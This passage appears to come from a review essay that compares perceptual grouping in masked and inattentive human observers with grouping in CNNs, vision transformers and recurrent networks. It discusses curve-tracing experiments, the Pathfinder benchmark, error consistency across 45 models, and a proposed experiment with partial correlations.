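The average response times of one random half of the participants correlated at 0.42 with those of the other half. Adeli and colleagues divide each network's correlation by this figure, which gives DINOv3, with a correlation of 0.35, a score of 0.83. This overstates the match because both halves contain noise. A model that predicted the true average times exactly would correlate with either half at roughly $\sqrt{0.42}$, or 0.65. Dividing by 0.65 instead gives DINOv3 a score of 0.54 and leaves the ranking of the networks unchanged.

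Training matters, since ViTs with the same basic architecture range in accuracy from 70.6 to 91.9 per cent. Some of that range may come from the amount of data, because DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from much larger collections than the original DINO. Adeli and colleagues also took networks that had learned from labels and retrained the last block so that the similarities between patches matched those in DINOv3. Accuracy on the dots rose by about 8 to 18 points. For the two ViTs, the scores for predicting response times rose from 0.59 to about 0.7. Copying only DINOv3's summary vector for the whole image brought no improvement.

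The masked autoencoder did better here than the ViTs trained on labels, but it did worse than a ViT trained on labels in the tests by Li and colleagues. The two studies used different readouts, layers and pairs of patches, so any claim about whether a network groups whole objects should specify the readout.

### Does self-attention group by similarity?

Self-attention looks like a natural way to group patches of one object if their vectors are similar. Mehrani and Tsotsos argue this in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention* (2023). The attention step pulls patches with matching queries and keys toward a common representation. Mehrani and Tsotsos compare this to relaxation labelling, an older method that repeatedly adjusts the interpretation of each element to fit those of its neighbours. A transformer layer performs one round of this adjustment.

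They tested several families of transformers on rows of small shapes that alternated between two groups, which differed in a feature such as hue, size or orientation. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the average outputs of the attention step for the two groups on one feature channel, the grouping index is

$$GI = \frac{|A_1 - A_2|}{A_1 + A_2}$$

In a standard ViT, the index was above 0.2 in every layer, so one group had more than 1.5 times the output of the other. For hue, the index was above 0.6 in the first layer, a ratio of more than four to one.

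These values show that the output distinguishes the groups, but not that attention has joined their members. If every patch attended only to itself, red and green shapes would still produce different outputs, and the index would still be high. The assumption that attention links similar patches also needs qualifying. Pan, Philip and colleagues found in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* that in many ViTs, early layers attend more to similar patches, while late layers attend increasingly to dissimilar ones.

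The argument that self-attention is not attention in the human sense is more convincing. Human attention selects part of a scene and depends on goals and feedback, which can't change how a ViT processes an image partway through. Mehrani and Tsotsos also tested whether the networks' attention picks out an odd item among similar ones, as a salient object draws a person's eye. The networks generally gave more weight to the other items or to the background. A ViT's attention step is therefore no reason to compare it with attentive people rather than inattentive ones.

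### How strong is the mismatch?

Figure-ground assignment looks like the clearest conflict so far between networks and unconscious grouping, although the experiments on the two measured different things. Masks weaken the figure signal in V1, while networks without feedback distinguish figure from ground in photographs and in some artificial displays.

Lamme compared the responses of V1 neurons to identical lines. The nearest counterpart to V1 in a ViT is an early layer, and early layers were close to chance on the artificial displays. The networks succeed in later layers, which send no feedback to the early ones. The cortex could work similarly during the first sweep, with V4 beginning to separate figure from ground and V1 showing the result only after feedback. In that case, masking could abolish the signal in V1 without abolishing all figure-ground processing. This would not fully resolve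 the conflict, because masking also made the monkeys worse at finding the figure. Any signal that survived in V4 was apparently too weak to guide their eyes well.

The displays also differed, because Lamme's square was distinguished from its background only by the tilt of its lines, while the networks received regions with different textures or colours. His square is both surrounded and convex, so a ViT that can distinguish the tilts might well classify it as figure, but neither of the 2026 figure-ground studies used such a display. The networks were also tested without a mask, and their classifiers had been trained on thousands of labelled photographs. There is even less basis for comparison with whole objects, because the people in Adeli and colleagues' experiment could see each photograph clearly while they decided.

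A ViT is also a doubtful model of the first sweep. Mehrani and Tsotsos describe self-attention as a form of lateral interaction within a layer, and Lamme counts lateral signals within a brain area as recurrent processing. A ViT may therefore have a version of the recurrent processing that masking removes, spread over successive layers instead of over time. CNNs avoid this problem because they have no self-attention, but the figure-ground studies did not test any. Adeli and colleagues tested CNNs on whole objects, and the one trained to copy DINOv3 scored within about five points of DINOv3 itself. So a network can group patches into objects in a single pass without self-attention, at least after learning from a network that has it.

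## Grouping that proceeds in steps along a curve

Recognising a horse in a photograph helps a person judge that two dots lie on the same horse, but curve-tracing tasks remove that help. The display contains two or more winding curves, often close together or tangled. One dot lies on one of the curves, and a second dot lies either farther along the same curve or on another. The person says whether both dots lie on the same curve.

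The line near each dot doesn't show whether the two dots lie on the same curve, because identical stretches of line can occur in displays with either answer. The distance between the dots doesn't help if the experimenter keeps it the same in both cases. Good continuation can link one piece of line to the next, but a single wrong link can reverse the answer.

### How people trace

In a 1986 experiment that *Cognitive programs* describes, Jolicoeur and colleagues asked people whether two Xs lay on the same curve. When the Xs did, response times rose with the distance between them along the curve, by an average of about 25 milliseconds per degree of visual angle.

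Yet people who move closer to the screen take about as long as before, although the curve now covers more degrees. *Serial grouping of 2D-image regions with object-based attention in humans*, by Jeurissen, Self and Roelfsema, explains this with a "growth-cone" model, in which grouping spreads quickly where there is room and slowly where boundaries are close. Moving closer lengthens the curve but also widens the gaps, so the two effects cancel out. For solid regions, the model predicts a response time of

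$$RT = RT_0 + C \min_{p} \sum_{e \in p} \frac{\ell_e}{d_e}$$

where $p$ is a path between the dots that stays inside the region, $\ell_e$ is the length of each small step $e$ along it, and $d_e$ is the width of the largest circle that fits inside the region at that point. $RT_0$ covers everything except grouping, and $C$ is the time needed to advance by one circle.

Jeurissen and colleagues first showed people two adjacent wedges. People kept their eyes on a dot at the narrow end of one wedge and judged whether a second dot lay on the same wedge. They responded more slowly when the second dot was farther away or near an edge. The model explained 72 per cent of the variation in average response times, compared with 49 per cent for distance alone, and gave a $C$ of 22 milliseconds. With scrambled outlines of animals and vehicles, it explained 58 per cent and $C$ was 24 milliseconds. It did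 no better than simpler models for colour photographs and detailed cartoons, perhaps because it used only the objects' outlines and not the lines and textures inside them.

A third experiment measured the spread of attention without asking participants to group anything. They saw a cue at one end of a bar and pressed a key when a target appeared. Targets at the far end of the cued bar had an advantage over equally distant targets on another bar. This advantage peaked after 344 milliseconds for broad bars and 463 milliseconds for narrow ones, which gives about 31 milliseconds per circle.

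### Activity that spreads along the curve

Recordings from monkeys show a similar progression in V1. *How the visual brain can learn to parse images* (Mollard, Bohte and Roelfsema, 2026) reviews experiments in which a monkey had to look at the dot connected by a curve to its fixation point. Neurons with receptive fields on the connected curve at first responded like those with receptive fields on the other curve. After a delay, the neurons on the connected curve fired more strongly, and the increase came later for neurons farther along it. When the experimenters narrowed the gap between the curves at one place, the increase was delayed for neurons beyond that place but not for those before it. A general loss of visibility in crowded displays would not easily explain that pattern.

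This is the incremental grouping that Roelfsema and Houtkamp distinguish from base grouping. As a procedure, it has three steps:

1. Label the element under the first dot.
2. Label every element in the image that directly continues a labelled one.
3. Answer "same" if the label has reached the second dot, and "different" if step 2 added nothing new. Otherwise, repeat step 2.

If $E$ is the set of elements in the image, $S_t$ the set labelled after $t$ rounds and $N(S_t)$ the set of direct continuations of $S_t$, each round computes

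$$S_{t+1} = S_t \cup \big(N(S_t) \cap E\big)$$

In the cortex, the label would be the increase in firing. The timing is plausible. V1 neurons with adjacent receptive fields are 2 to 4 millimetres apart, so if each step takes about 25 milliseconds, the signal travels at 8 to 16 centimetres per second. Jeurissen and colleagues note that this is within the range others have measured for signals travelling sideways through visual cortex.

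### Counting the steps

Suppose two dots lie 81 pixels apart on a straight line. A second line runs close beside the first for 27 of those pixels, and no other line is close along the remaining 54. Spreading the label from one dot to the other, one pixel at a time, takes 81 steps.

In a convolutional network, some unit must receive input from both dots and everything between them, a span of 82 pixels. With three-pixel filters and a stride of 1, a unit's receptive field after $L$ layers is $1 + 2L$ pixels wide, so the network needs at least 41 layers. With 15-pixel filters, the width is $1 + 14L$ and six layers are enough.

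A process with several scales can use 27-pixel units where there is room and three-pixel units beside the other line. It takes two steps for the open stretch and nine for the crowded one. Enlarging the picture three times changes the counts as follows:

| Process | Original picture | Enlarged picture |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading one pixel at a time | 81 steps | 243 steps |
| Layers of three-pixel filters | 41 layers | 122 layers |
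| Layers of 15-pixel filters | 6 layers | 18 layers |
| Spreading at several scales | 11 steps | 11 steps |

The last count assumes that the process also has 81-pixel units. At 24 milliseconds a step, the process would take about 264 milliseconds for either picture, or 72 without the second line.

The layer counts are minimums, because a unit that receives input from the whole line must still distinguish that line from every similar arrangement. Larger strides would reduce the number of layers needed but blur the narrow gap. Spreading can also continue until it reaches the end of the curve, while a fixed stack of layers limits the number of steps.

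Mollard and colleagues built a recurrent network that spreads activity at four scales. After training on curves of up to seven pixels, it correctly traced all fifteen 30-pixel test curves. With some retraining for solid shapes, its step counts explained 55 per cent of the variation in people's response times for the scrambled outlines. Noise in the data limits any model to about 67 per cent. The researchers first trained a separate feedforward part to detect where each scale was safe to use, so the network did not learn everything by tracing.

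Feedforward features can also supply the links for a spreading process. In *Self-supervised transformers predict dynamics of object-based attention in humans*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2023) let attention spread between similar patches in a ViT trained without labels. The model predicted how response times varied when people judged two dots in photographs. But the spreading was added to the ViT, so the result does not show that the ViT itself works in steps.

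### Pathfinder and cluttered letters

In *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units*, Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2018) turned curve tracing into Pathfinder, a test for networks. Each image contains two long dashed paths, several shorter distractors and two white discs. The discs mark either both ends of one long path or one end of each. The long paths have 6, 9 or 14 dashes, and the number of possible shapes grows exponentially with length. If each dash could continue the path in three directions, there would be 243 shapes for six dashes and about 1.6 million for 14.

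The researchers trained networks on 900,000 images for each path length. Their recurrent network had a single layer, in which each unit repeatedly exchanged signals with its neighbours. It needed four rounds of exchange for paths of 6 dashes, six for 9 dashes and eight for 14. Feedforward networks with a single layer could learn only the shortest paths. Among those with five layers, only the version with the largest filters came close to the recurrent network on the longest paths.

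Much larger feedforward networks did solve the task. ResNet-152 succeeded with nearly 1,000 times as many parameters as the recurrent network. Three networks designed to label every pixel of an image also succeeded, with 200 to 400 times as many parameters as the recurrent network. One of these, U-Net, learned almost as quickly as the recurrent network.

Kim, Linsley and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling neural mechanisms for perceptual grouping*, added a task with two overlapping, distorted letters, in which the network had to judge whether two markers lay on the same letter. Following a continuous line can lead from one letter into the other, so knowing the shapes of letters helps. They compared versions of one network with horizontal connections within a layer, top-down connections from higher layers, both or neither. As difficulty rose, the networks fared as follows:

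| Network | Pathfinder | Cluttered letters |
|---|---|---|
| No recurrent connections | Struggled | Struggled |
| Horizontal connections only | Solved | Struggled even when easy |
| Top-down connections only | Struggled with longer paths | Solved |
| Both kinds | Solved | Solved |
| ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 | Solved | Failed |
| ResNet-18 and U-Net | Struggled with longer paths | Solved |

These results depend on how efficiently networks learn as well as on what they can compute. Kim and colleagues deliberately limited the data to 60,000 images for Pathfinder and 45,000 for letters. U-Net had solved Pathfinder with 900,000 images, and ResNet-50 solved the letter task when its data was increased fourfold. ResNet-50 also failed on the longest paths in the 2018 study but succeeded in Kim and colleagues' study with far fewer images, after a search over learning rates. A feedforward network's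 failure on Pathfinder may therefore reflect its training as much as its architecture.

Kim and colleagues correlated each network's confidence on the hardest Pathfinder images with people's accuracy, then divided by the highest correlation that noise in the human data allowed. The network with only horizontal connections scored 0.72, the one with both kinds 0.62, ResNet-152 0.43 and ResNet-50 0.23. So networks that solve the same task can differ a good deal in which images are hard for them. The participants saw the images clearly and had 800 to 1,300 milliseconds to respond, so the scores measure resemblance to conscious tracing.

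### Later networks

Early results for transformers on Pathfinder were poor, partly because a standard benchmark presents each image as a single row of pixels. *Any-Subgroup Equivariant Networks via Symmetry Breaking* (2026) notes that giving the network each pixel's row and column works better. The training procedure matters even more. Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, first trained transformers to fill in hidden pixels in the task's own images, with half the pixels missing, and only then taught them the answers. Path-X is a version of the task with 16 times as many pixels, and guessing gives 50 per cent on both:

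| Network | Training | Pathfinder | Path-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Answers only | 71.4% | Chance |
| Small transformer | Hidden pixels, then answers | 88.5% | 87.7% |
| Larger transformer | Answers only | 76.6% | 84.7% |
| Larger transformer | Hidden pixels, then answers | 94.2% | 93.0% |
| S4 | Answers only | 94.2% | 96.4% |
| S4 | Hidden pixels, then answers | 94.9% | 96.9% |

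S4 is a network that updates a running state from pixel to pixel, following their order in the row and not the curve, so its success is not evidence for spreading along a path. The extra training helped transformers even when Amos and colleagues gave both procedures the same amount of computing. On a still larger version with 65,536 pixels, the extra training raised S4's accuracy from 67.8 to 87.1 per cent, while transformers required too much computing to run.

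Other connectivity tasks remain hard for plain ViTs. Lotfi, Fini and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Sketch*, trained ViTs with up to 632 million parameters on a million images per task. The networks had to judge, for example, whether a tangle was one closed string or two, and none did better than guessing. Lotfi and colleagues attribute this to how little any small part of the image reveals. They define a task's "globality" as the smallest number $k$ of patches $X_{i_1}, \ldots, X_{i_k}$ for which

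$$I(X_{i_1}, \ldots, X_{i_k}; Y) \ge \alpha$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer, $I$ measures how much the patches reveal about it and $\alpha$ is a chosen threshold. One patch with whiskers is good evidence for a cat, so a network can start learning from it. A few patches of a tangle offer no such start. Filling in hidden pixels probably helps on Pathfinder because a missing piece of path depends mostly on its neighbours, which gives the network something local to learn first.

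Lotfi and colleagues gave ViTs a different start by also training them to produce a picture with one connected part coloured in. Large ViTs then solved mazes and a task with rings of linked points, but not the strings. On the rings, they learned to colour the starting point first, then its neighbours, and so on outward. This order of learning resembled the spreading procedure, although the finished network coloured everything in one pass. On mazes harder than those in training, such a ViT got 54.4 per cent right. A recurrent version that coloured a little at a time and used each resulting picture as its next input got 99.8 per cent.

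Recurrent networks can also generalise to longer paths in Pathfinder. In *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels*, Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks on paths of 9, 14 and 18 segments. These networks set their own number of processing rounds. The best reached 92.9 per cent accuracy on 21 segments and 85.8 per cent on 24, using more rounds than it typically used for short paths. A feedforward ResNet-30 stayed at 50 per cent, but it had not learned the shorter paths either, so this did not fairly test whether it could generalise. Recurrence alone was not enough, because a ResNet that reused the same weights in a loop also failed.

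Crowding also impairs models that combine a ViT with a language model. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, asked such models to list the coloured dots along a spiral. As the turns moved closer together, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 94.7 to 20.3 per cent, while people's fell only from 100 to 98.6. Letting the model reason in writing added 55.5 points at the tightest spacing. Its reasoning was almost seven times as long at the tightest spacing as at the loosest, which resembles the way people trace more slowly in crowded displays. However, the model often reconstructed the spiral's geometry instead of following the line.

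Hong and colleagues found that the problem begins in the visual part of a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They trained a linear classifier to identify the next dot on a path from the model's representation of the image patch containing the current dot. The classifier's accuracy fell from 57.0 per cent with no other path nearby to 48.4 per cent with one and 36.6 per cent with two. The current dot's colour remained perfectly readable in all three conditions.

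### Curves that people do not report seeing

No published experiment seems to have tested curve tracing on displays that people do not report seeing. Prieto and colleagues mention contour integration and illusory contours among the kinds of organisation that others have found with subliminal displays, but they do not mention curve tracing.

Both Roelfsema's theory and Lamme's predict that masking will prevent people from tracing a long curve, because the label spreads through recurrent connections. People might still group a short, uncrowded stretch if single neurons already respond to the whole of it. But a failure under sandwich masking would be hard to interpret, because each step takes 22 to 31 milliseconds. A mask that arrives after 40 milliseconds leaves time for only one or two steps, whether or not tracing requires awareness.

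The theories seem to disagree about what happens without attention. Lamme holds that the visual system groups distant elements even in unattended displays. For Roelfsema, the spreading label is itself attention, and Jeurissen and colleagues cite evidence that it can spread along only one curve at a time. If so, people who are attending to something else should fail to trace a curve, even when the curve is in plain view.

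The closest data on attention concern a simpler ability, joining separate segments into a contour. In *Perceptual load modulates contour integration in conscious and unconscious states*, 19 people did another task while aligned segments formed circles or S-shapes. Afterwards, 11 counted as unaware of the circles and 15 as unaware of the S-shapes. The experiment can show whether unnoticed segments form a contour, but not whether anything spreads along the contour from one end to the other.

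A direct test could adapt the experiment with the bars by using rapid flicker to hide two winding curves. The experimenter would show a visible cue at one end of one curve, then visible targets after various delays and at various distances along both curves. If the advantage for targets on the cued curve appeared later at greater distances along it, even when the straight-line distance from the cue was the same, the cue's effect would be spreading along a curve that people could not see.

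## How closely the two lists match

The table below gives one verdict per cue. "Yes" means the usual test found grouping, and "no" means a suitable test found none. "Mixed" means the result depends on the display, the network or the measure, or a positive result has an obvious simpler explanation. A filter that responds to a whole stripe of dots counts as grouping, because base grouping includes it. The network columns cover networks as first trained, without extra training on the cue.

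| Cue | Masking list | Inattention list | CNNs | ViTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mixed |
| Similarity | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Mixed |
| Connectedness | Mixed | Yes | Untested | Untested |
| Common region | Mixed | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Good continuation | Mixed | Yes | Mixed | Mixed |
| Whole shape from scattered parts | Mixed | Untested | Mixed | Mixed |
| Symmetry | No | Untested | Untested | Mixed |
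| Closure | Mixed | Untested | Mixed | Mixed |
| Illusory contours | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Completion behind an occluder | Mixed | Untested | No | Yes |
| Figure-ground assignment | No | Mixed | Mixed | Yes |
| Grouping of whole objects | Untested | Untested | Mixed | Yes |
| Curve tracing | Untested | Untested | Untested | Mixed |

The table's "no" for CNNs and occluders comes from experiments by Jacob and colleagues (2020), which Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) review in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*. Networks trained on photographs did not represent one shape as lying behind another. The entry for symmetry in ViTs draws on an experiment by Li and colleagues, who hid one dot of a mirror-symmetrical pattern from a masked autoencoder. When they moved the hidden dot's distant counterpart by up to 12 pixels, the dot that the network drew moved with it.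 The drawn dot became fainter when they disrupted the symmetry of the other dots.

Only two of the thirteen rows, proximity and illusory contours, have a firm answer for both masking and CNNs, and the answers agree in both. ViTs also share two firm rows with the masking list, illusory contours and figure-ground assignment, but the answers disagree in both. So CNNs fit the conjecture about a single feedforward pass better than ViTs do, but on very little evidence. If the yes-or-no answers were random, two rows would both agree one time in four. The "no" for CNNs on illusory contours also depends mainly on AlexNet, and the "no" for figure-ground assignment under masking depends mainly on recordings from monkeys.

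### Rules for counting a match

Filling in more cells would not be enough, because the same network can get a "yes" or a "no" depending on how the experimenter tests it.

The most obvious choice to settle in advance is whether to allow extra training. AlexNet's "mixed" for good continuation would become "yes" if it could be trained on contours. But a retrained network may learn something other than the intended relation. In a commentary on the article by Bowers and colleagues, Kellman, Baker and colleagues (2023) describe retraining object-recognition networks to judge whether a dot lay inside a closed contour, or to compare the number of sides of two polygons. The networks did better than chance on the kind of display they had trained on but fell to chance on new kinds, whereas people learned these relations from a few examples and applied them to new displays. A retrained network should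 therefore get a "yes" only if it succeeds on displays unlike those in its training.

How well the networks match people also depends on which layer is measured. Bowers and colleagues count the dot experiments by Biscione and Bowers as a failure because the networks treated images as more alike once the extra dots were added. That is true of the middle layers, but most of the CNNs showed the human pattern at the output. Both descriptions are defensible, so the experimenter has to choose the layer before seeing the results.

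A network may also carry information that it does not use. In one earlier study, researchers compared the similarities among a network's responses to photographs with those among its responses to line drawings, and concluded that the network represents objects in an abstract way that covers both. But when Kellman and colleagues tested whether two such networks, AlexNet and VGG-19, could name objects from their outlines, neither network's first choice was ever correct, and for 78 per cent of the objects a random guess would have done better. To show that a network uses a grouping, an experimenter has to alter the activity that carries it and see whether the output changes, as Arnold and Gröbner did with an attention head in BEiT.

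The distinction between information that is used and information that can be decoded also applies to people. Priming shows that a grouping affected a response, while a classifier trained on EEG shows only that the brain signals contained information about the grouping. The masking list relies heavily on priming, and the inattention list largely on brain signals. A fair comparison would match the masking list with what networks use and the inattention list with what an experimenter can decode from the networks.

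Finally, people and networks should get the same displays. For the two "yes" entries for proximity, under masking and in CNNs, people saw masked rows and columns, while the networks received pairs of dots. Even with identical displays, researchers must choose how many pixels represent one degree of visual angle. The resulting spacing in pixels determines which layers have receptive fields wide enough to cover two dots.

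### A worked example

Some agreement between two columns will occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cues on which the columns agree, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share on which unrelated columns with the same totals would agree. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

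The following values are invented. Of ten cues, masked observers and a network both group by four, and neither groups by three, so they agree on seven. Two more cues work only in people and one only in the network. People therefore group by six cues and the network by five, which gives

$$p_{\text{exp}} = 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.5, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.7 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.4$$

Now suppose that two of the four shared cues had given mixed results in the network, and that the scorer had counted "mixed" as "yes". Other rules would give other answers:

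| Rule for the two mixed cells (invented data) | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as "yes" | 7 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Leave out | 5 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Count as "no" | 5 of 10 | 0.46 | 0.07 |

Recoding can also raise kappa. If the two mixed cells had been the ones where only people grouped, and the scorer had counted them as "no", changing them to "yes" would give agreement on nine cues and a kappa of 0.78.

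In the real table, the masking and CNN columns each have six mixed cells out of thirteen, so a kappa calculated from it would mostly reflect the rule for coding mixed cells. Ten cues are also too few, even when every cell is firm. If each cue had an even chance of agreeing, seven or more of the ten would agree about 17 per cent of the time. The cues are not independent either, since closure, illusory contours and whole shapes probably share some of their processing.

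### Forty-five models and the people who saw the displays

Comparing responses to single images instead of whole cues gives more data. Error consistency does this with the same formula, but $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images that two observers both get right or both get wrong. Error consistency is zero if their errors coincide only as often as expected from their accuracies.

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, built four tasks from earlier experiments on people and gave them to 45 models:

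| Task | Cue | Test items | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object in a black silhouette, from 16 choices | Closure | 80 | Ten observers |
| Pick the odd colour out of three | Similarity | 120 | Judgements by 20 online workers |
| Count the colours in a scatterplot | Similarity | 40 | A published limit of 6 to 12 colours |
| Pick the odd object out of three | Similarity | 500 | The most common human choice |

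Fifteen of the models were image encoders, including CNNs and ViTs, which turn an image into a list of numbers. Athreya and Malladi either compared these lists directly, taking the odd item to be the one outside the most similar pair, or trained a simple readout on separate images. The other 30 models combine vision with language and answered in text. Seven of these were open and 23 were closed commercial models.

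Only the silhouette task allowed a measure of error consistency. The ten observers were right 71.9 per cent of the time, and the average kappa between two of them was 0.489. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the observers, but only four of those matched or exceeded that kappa. They are the first four models in this table, which also shows a selection of the encoders:

| Model | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
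|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| CLIP, a ViT trained on images and captions | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| DINOv2, a ViT trained without labels | 80.0% | 0.441 |
| ConvNeXt, a CNN trained on object labels | 80.0% | 0.373 |
| SigLIP, a ViT trained on images and captions | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| ResNet-50, a CNN trained on object labels | 73.8% | 0.315 |
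| ViT trained on object labels | 76.2% | 0.218 |
| Masked autoencoder, a ViT | 38.8% | 0.188 |

A model might match the average of ten people more easily than one person matches another. Athreya and Malladi checked this by scoring each observer against the other nine, and the average kappa was almost the same, at 0.487.

The differences between neighbouring models are less certain. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, found that the 95 per cent confidence interval for kappa is about 0.2 wide even with 400 images. It would be roughly twice as wide with 80 images, so CLIP might well match people and GPT-5.4 Pro might not. They also show that kappa cannot be high when two observers differ greatly in accuracy. The masked autoencoder's accuracy was so low that it could not have scored above about 0.4, however human-like its errors were. Klein and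 colleagues recommend choosing images that people get right half the time, which removes this dependence on the model's accuracy.

The models' rankings varied a good deal between tasks, with rank correlations from 0.15 to 0.62. DINOv2 was the best encoder at picking the odd colour, and CLIP at picking the odd object. BEiT counted colours correctly in 92.5 per cent of scatterplots but had the lowest kappa on silhouettes. No family of models showed the human limit on counting colours. The models showed little sign of a general tendency to group as people do. Architecture seems to matter less than training, since ViTs had both the highest and the lowest kappas among the encoders.

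These tasks may not test grouping much. The silhouettes are filled shapes with complete outlines, so there are no gaps to close, and the task tests shape recognition more than closure. Picking the odd colour requires judging similarity but not grouping. Counting colours in a scatterplot comes closer, because it requires treating the dots of one colour as a set. The results for similarity are also mixed. ResNet-50 agreed with people on 51.7 per cent of the colour trials and ConvNeXt on 36.7 per cent, while always choosing the same position would have given 35 per cent agreement.

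The human data also come from people who consciously saw the displays, so agreement with them does not count towards the masking list or the inattention list. The four top models are also not clean cases of feedforward vision, because they answer in text, as GPT-4o does, and feed each step of their output back in. The highest kappa among the encoders was 0.453. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, found a similar range for models and people, from 0.15 to 0.45.

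### Can different mechanisms produce the same score?

Even a higher kappa would not show that a network groups elements the way people do. Bowers and colleagues borrow an example from Guest and Martin in which the time on a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, though the two clocks work quite differently.

They also describe an experiment in which this happened with networks. Dujmović and colleagues added small patches of pixels to photographs, so that the position of the patch gave away the object's category. A network trained on these pictures learned to rely on the patches. The experimenters then measured how similar the network's responses to different pictures were, and compared this pattern of similarities with the pattern for neurons in monkey IT. For some placements of the patches, the two patterns matched as closely as they did for a network trained on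 ordinary photographs, even though the network was relying on the patches instead of the objects.

Bowers and colleagues blame research that ranks networks by how well they predict responses to large, varied sets of images. An average over such a set does not show which features produce the agreement. Shape and texture usually go together in photographs, so a network that uses texture can predict the responses of a brain that uses shape. Bowers and colleagues prefer controlled experiments that change one feature at a time, as most grouping experiments do.

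Their article drew many replies. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, accept that networks lack a human-like sensitivity to Gestalt cues but say such failures describe networks at one point in time. They point out that networks once relied on texture and that some now rely on shape about as much as people do. They also object to singling out networks when, for many of these findings, no other model that works on actual images succeeds either. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, would keep the networks but shift their tasks towards understanding scenes and preparing actions.

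Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* that a network can in principle carry out any computation, so a failure refutes one model and not the whole approach. They also reject the choice between benchmarks and controlled experiments, and say a good model should account for both. Controlled experiments can reflect the theorist's assumptions and miss what vision has to do in natural scenes, while large sets of natural images may fail to distinguish between mechanisms.

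In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues deny wanting to abandon networks. They agree that controlled experiments also test predictions, but say that only these experiments help explain why a prediction succeeds. They ask for severe tests, which a false claim would probably fail. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) applies the same standard, under which agreement with the data supports a claim only if the method could have shown the claim to be false.

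The replies are persuasive about the future of networks as models, and they are a good reason to date every "no" in the table, but they don't really address the example of the clocks. The table avoids the worst of that problem because it draws mainly on controlled experiments. Counting matching cells brings some of it back, though, since the columns could match only because some cues are stronger than others. If masking weakens every cue, only the strong ones will still affect responses, and a poorly trained network may also pick up only the strong ones. The two columns would then agree even if masked vision and the network had nothing else in common.

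### The missing experiment

To test that explanation, an experimenter could show the same displays to networks, to people who see them masked or without paying attention, and to people who consciously see and attend to them. None of the studies behind the table made this full comparison. In *Modelling human vision needs to account for subjective experience* (2023), Koculak and Wierzchoń argue that people can categorise objects correctly while denying that they saw them, so matching their answers is not the same as matching conscious vision.

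The displays should cover many cues, each at several strengths. Every display needs a control that keeps the same elements but disrupts the relation that groups them, as Doshi and colleagues did by rotating each patch of a contour in place. No single element should be enough to determine the answer.

Priming is a better measure than error consistency, which would not work for the masked observers. If they cannot see a display, their answers about it are guesses, and guesses have a kappa of about zero with any other set of answers. To measure priming, all the human groups could respond to a visible target that follows the display, and one group would see masks at several intervals. For inattention, the attentional blink is more practical than inattentional blindness, which yields only one useful trial per person. The networks should include CNNs, ViTs and recurrent networks with similar training,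 and the experimenter should choose the layer and readout in advance.

For each display, the experimenter would then have a grouping effect in the network ($N$), in masked observers ($M$) and in attentive observers ($A$). The useful figure is the correlation between network and masked observers after allowing for what both share with attentive observers:

$$r_{NM \cdot A} = \frac{r_{NM} - r_{NA}\,r_{MA}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{NA}^2)(1 - r_{MA}^2)}}$$

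Suppose, as an invented example, that the network correlates at 0.5 with masked observers and 0.6 with attentive ones, and that the two groups correlate at 0.7 with each other. The formula gives 0.08/0.57, or about 0.14, so most of the apparent match with masked vision would come from the strength of the cues. If the network correlated at only 0.2 with attentive observers, the result would be 0.36/0.70, or about 0.51, and the network would share something with masked vision in particular.

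The conjecture predicts the second outcome for feedforward networks. It also predicts that a recurrent network will resemble masked observers after its first step and will come to resemble attentive observers more closely after further steps. Repeating the analysis with inattentive observers would test Lamme's claim that inattention leaves recurrent processing largely intact. If the claim is correct, inattentive observers should resemble the recurrent network's later steps.

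The experiment would need a lot of data, because masked primes often change response times by only about 20 milliseconds, which would make the effect for a single display very noisy. Noise in the attentive group's results is the more serious problem. It makes the formula remove too little of what all three share, so the network seems to match masked vision more closely than it does. The experimenter should therefore measure how reliable each group's results are, for instance by correlating two halves of the data, and correct for the noise before comparing the networks.

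## What a match would and would not show about network grouping

Suppose someone ran this experiment and found that a feedforward network and masked observers grouped by the same cues, even after allowing for what both share with people who see the displays. One might then argue as follows:

1. The cues that still group elements under masking are those that a single feedforward pass can compute.
2. The network is feedforward and groups elements by the same cues.
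3. Therefore, the network's grouping is of the unconscious kind.

A match would not prove that the network groups the way people do unconsciously, because two systems can use the same cues in a single pass and still work differently. But a close match could make that conclusion more likely, if the premises hold and "unconscious" is meaningful when applied to a network.

### Which matches count as evidence

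Every cue that groups masked elements also groups elements that people see. Proximity is one such cue, so a network that groups by proximity matches people whether or not they see the elements. Cues that stop working under masking are more informative, because people group by them only when they see the elements.

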